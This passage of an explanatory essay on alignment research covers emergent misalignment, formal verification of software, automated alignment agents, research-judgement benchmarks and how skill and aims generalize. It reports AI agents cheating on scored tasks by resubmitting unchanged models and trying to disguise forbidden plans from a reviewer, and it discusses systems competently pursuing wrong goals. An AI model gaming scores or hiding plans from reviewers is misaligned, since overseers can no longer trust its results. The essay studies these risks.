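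The researchers also trained a copy on examples in which users asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class on computer security. This copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the harm came less from the code than from what the examples implied about the intentions of whoever was answering. The model could pick up this fact about people's motives from text.

It is hard to see what a body would have added, although someone might argue that an aversion to harm rooted in one's own pain would survive training on a few thousand bad examples. Nobody seems to have tested this. A first step would be to repeat the training on matched models like those of Wu and colleagues, one trained with real images and the other with blank filler. Images are a poor substitute for pain, so finding no difference between the models would not rule out an effect of pain.

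### What a software proof covers

If developers can't be sure what a system has learned, they might prove that its output is safe. This approach is most advanced in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

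The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since the number of different files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software turned the existing tests into formal statements about every input up to that size, and Claude proved them. The proofs are about 180 million lines long and are written for the proof assistant Rocq. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was an overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

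EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the guarantee:

| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 test entry points in the 123 libraries | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| The program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | Whether its output is correct |
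| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | Other processors, and real machines that behave differently from the model |

The third row matters most for alignment. A function that is supposed to return the larger of two numbers but always returns 0 will never crash, so it could pass a check that only looks for crashes. To rule out such errors, someone has to write down what the correct output is. This was possible for one program because the zlib compression format has a published standard. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to that standard. *Who watches the watchers* describes a separate project in which ten AI agents wrote their own version of zlib and proved things about it in Lean. As agents do more of the programming and proving, it becomes more important that somebody reads the specification.

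Having a body could help with that reading. For example, a proof might show that a robot arm never moves faster than 25 centimetres per second. The arm could still press someone's hand slowly against a table until the bones broke, because the proof covers speed but not force. A person might notice the omission at once, but so might a model that has read accident reports, and either would find it by running a simulation that includes force. People also overlook a great deal despite having bodies, as the hundreds of bugs show.

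Most of what we want from an AI system is harder to specify than the safe use of a robot arm. Mathematicians could check Lean's definition of the zeta function against a textbook formula, but no such formula exists for "don't mislead the user" or "don't harm anyone". Proofs can still help by showing that software cannot crash in certain ways, which gives an attacker or a misbehaving AI agent fewer ways to break into it, whatever the intruder's aims.

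### Alignment failures with a score

Researchers can measure some alignment failures without formally defining them, by testing how often they occur. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten such failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could keep making new attempts for up to 48 hours.

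The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If a model answers truthfully 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, it has gained 30 of the 40 possible points, or 75%. The agents had to improve on several tests at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that achieves 64% of the possible improvement on one test and 4% on another has an ordinary average of 34%, but a geometric mean of √(0.64 × 0.04) = 16%.

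For all ten failures, the agents' leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all of the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them. Agents without bodies therefore produced alignment methods that generalized. This depended on variety, because when the agents optimized for a single test, the improvement did not carry over, much as the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal when the coin never moved.

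The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. On all seven failures these people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not see their scores and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure benefits from luck because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' lead may be due more to repeated feedback than to better ideas.

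Feedback can also reward the wrong thing. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and in a few it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. Researchers at Arcadia Impact ran similar experiments and found that the metrics often failed to capture what the task was meant to achieve, and that people who looked through the agents' long logs often formed false impressions. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases.

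In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But the trial measured the same ten failures. If a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it, an agent has no score to optimize, and such failures may matter most in more capable systems.

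### Choosing between research proposals

Deciding which failures to look for, and how, requires judgement that is much harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts and 50% for guessing. Almost all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance, although those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

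With so few pairs, Fable 5's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The human figure is also uncertain, partly because for many pairs no second researcher had rated both proposals, so the comparison used scores that could come from two different people. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%. People probably do better than the models on this test, but the size of the gap is unknown.

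Some of the models' errors seem to come from a correctable bias. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had not covered. The instructions asked human raters not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but the models did. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. That is well below chance, which suggests a systematic bias rather than ignorance. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

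Having a body would probably not have helped, because the proposals were about topics such as monitoring software and attacks on chatbots, which don't require a sense of space or touch. The human raters all had bodies, yet before discussing the proposals they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance and far below the 77% figure. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. It rose to 68% only among preferences that the raters still held with strong confidence after a discussion, and the benchmark kept only the clearest of those.

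Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model apparently could not search the web. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead had six models write over 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but were far behind on concrete approaches. However, this comparison would count a good idea that no one pursued as a miss.

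Weak judgement is dangerous in alignment research because its errors can go unnoticed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AI agents involved intends to deceive anyone. Suppose a safety case rests on five studies, each with a 10% chance of wrongly finding the system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

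This is the bodily argument's strongest application to research. If people's errors come partly from how bodies work and models' errors from how text works, people and models might at least fail on different problems, and using both would be safer than using either alone. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that human researchers also share systematic biases. A second model with different training might provide some of the same protection. The benefit depends on how much the errors overlap, which researchers could measure without deciding which learner understands more.

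### When generalization is too good

Yudkowsky has nearly the opposite worry, and reads the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning that AI may soon generalize too well. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He compares the news to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. The uranium is not an immediate threat, because weapons need about 90%, but the same process might enrich it further.

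On this view, feedback would make up for the lack of a body in AI research, as it does in mathematics. Some evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments when they can see each result before planning the next one. Another AI agent wrote the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

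Opus 5.5 did not take the test of research proposals, so the two studies can't be compared model by model. Still, the contrast between them fits the missing-feedback explanation. In Sherburn's tasks, the research problem was already chosen and a score showed whether an experiment had worked, whereas the test of research proposals had no experiment to learn from.

Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium assumes what is in dispute. Physicists know that the same machines can enrich uranium further, but nobody knows whether training on proofs extends as smoothly to AI research. Experiments also give feedback more slowly than Lean does. If a model practised on as many research problems as AlphaProof did on formal ones, about 80 million, and used 40 chip-hours on each, it would need 3.2 billion chip-hours, or over four months on a million chips. That would be expensive but possible, and a model might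 learn from far fewer problems. Sherburn's measure of computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the models' final scores show no such acceleration.

Poor and good generalization are dangerous in different ways because a system's skill and its aims can generalize separately:

| In a new situation | Aims carry over | Aims do not carry over |
|---|---|---|
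| Skill carries over | The system does what people intended | It pursues the wrong goal competently |
| Skill does not carry over | It tries to help and makes mistakes | It pursues the wrong goal badly |

If a system's skill breaks down, the danger is that it will make mistakes, such as approving the painful scanner. People can limit the damage by testing systems in new conditions, keeping them to familiar tasks and checking their work. Mistakes can still be deadly, especially if the system sounds confident, but a system that lacks skill is less able to evade correction.

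If a system's skills carry over to new situations but its aims do not, it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent. If the CoinRun agent had forgotten how to jump, it would have fallen into the first pit, and its wrong goal would hardly have mattered. High scores offer little reassurance, because a system with the wrong aim can still score well when that aim happens to lead to the actions its developers intended.

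Speed adds to this danger. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. An agent can test a faster training method in hours, but some failures may appear only after days of unsupervised work.

Giving AI systems bodily experience, as Zahavy proposes with simulated worlds, would therefore not be a safety measure in itself. It might reduce mistakes about physical harm, but it would probably also make the systems more capable in the physical world, where they would pursue any wrong aims more effectively.
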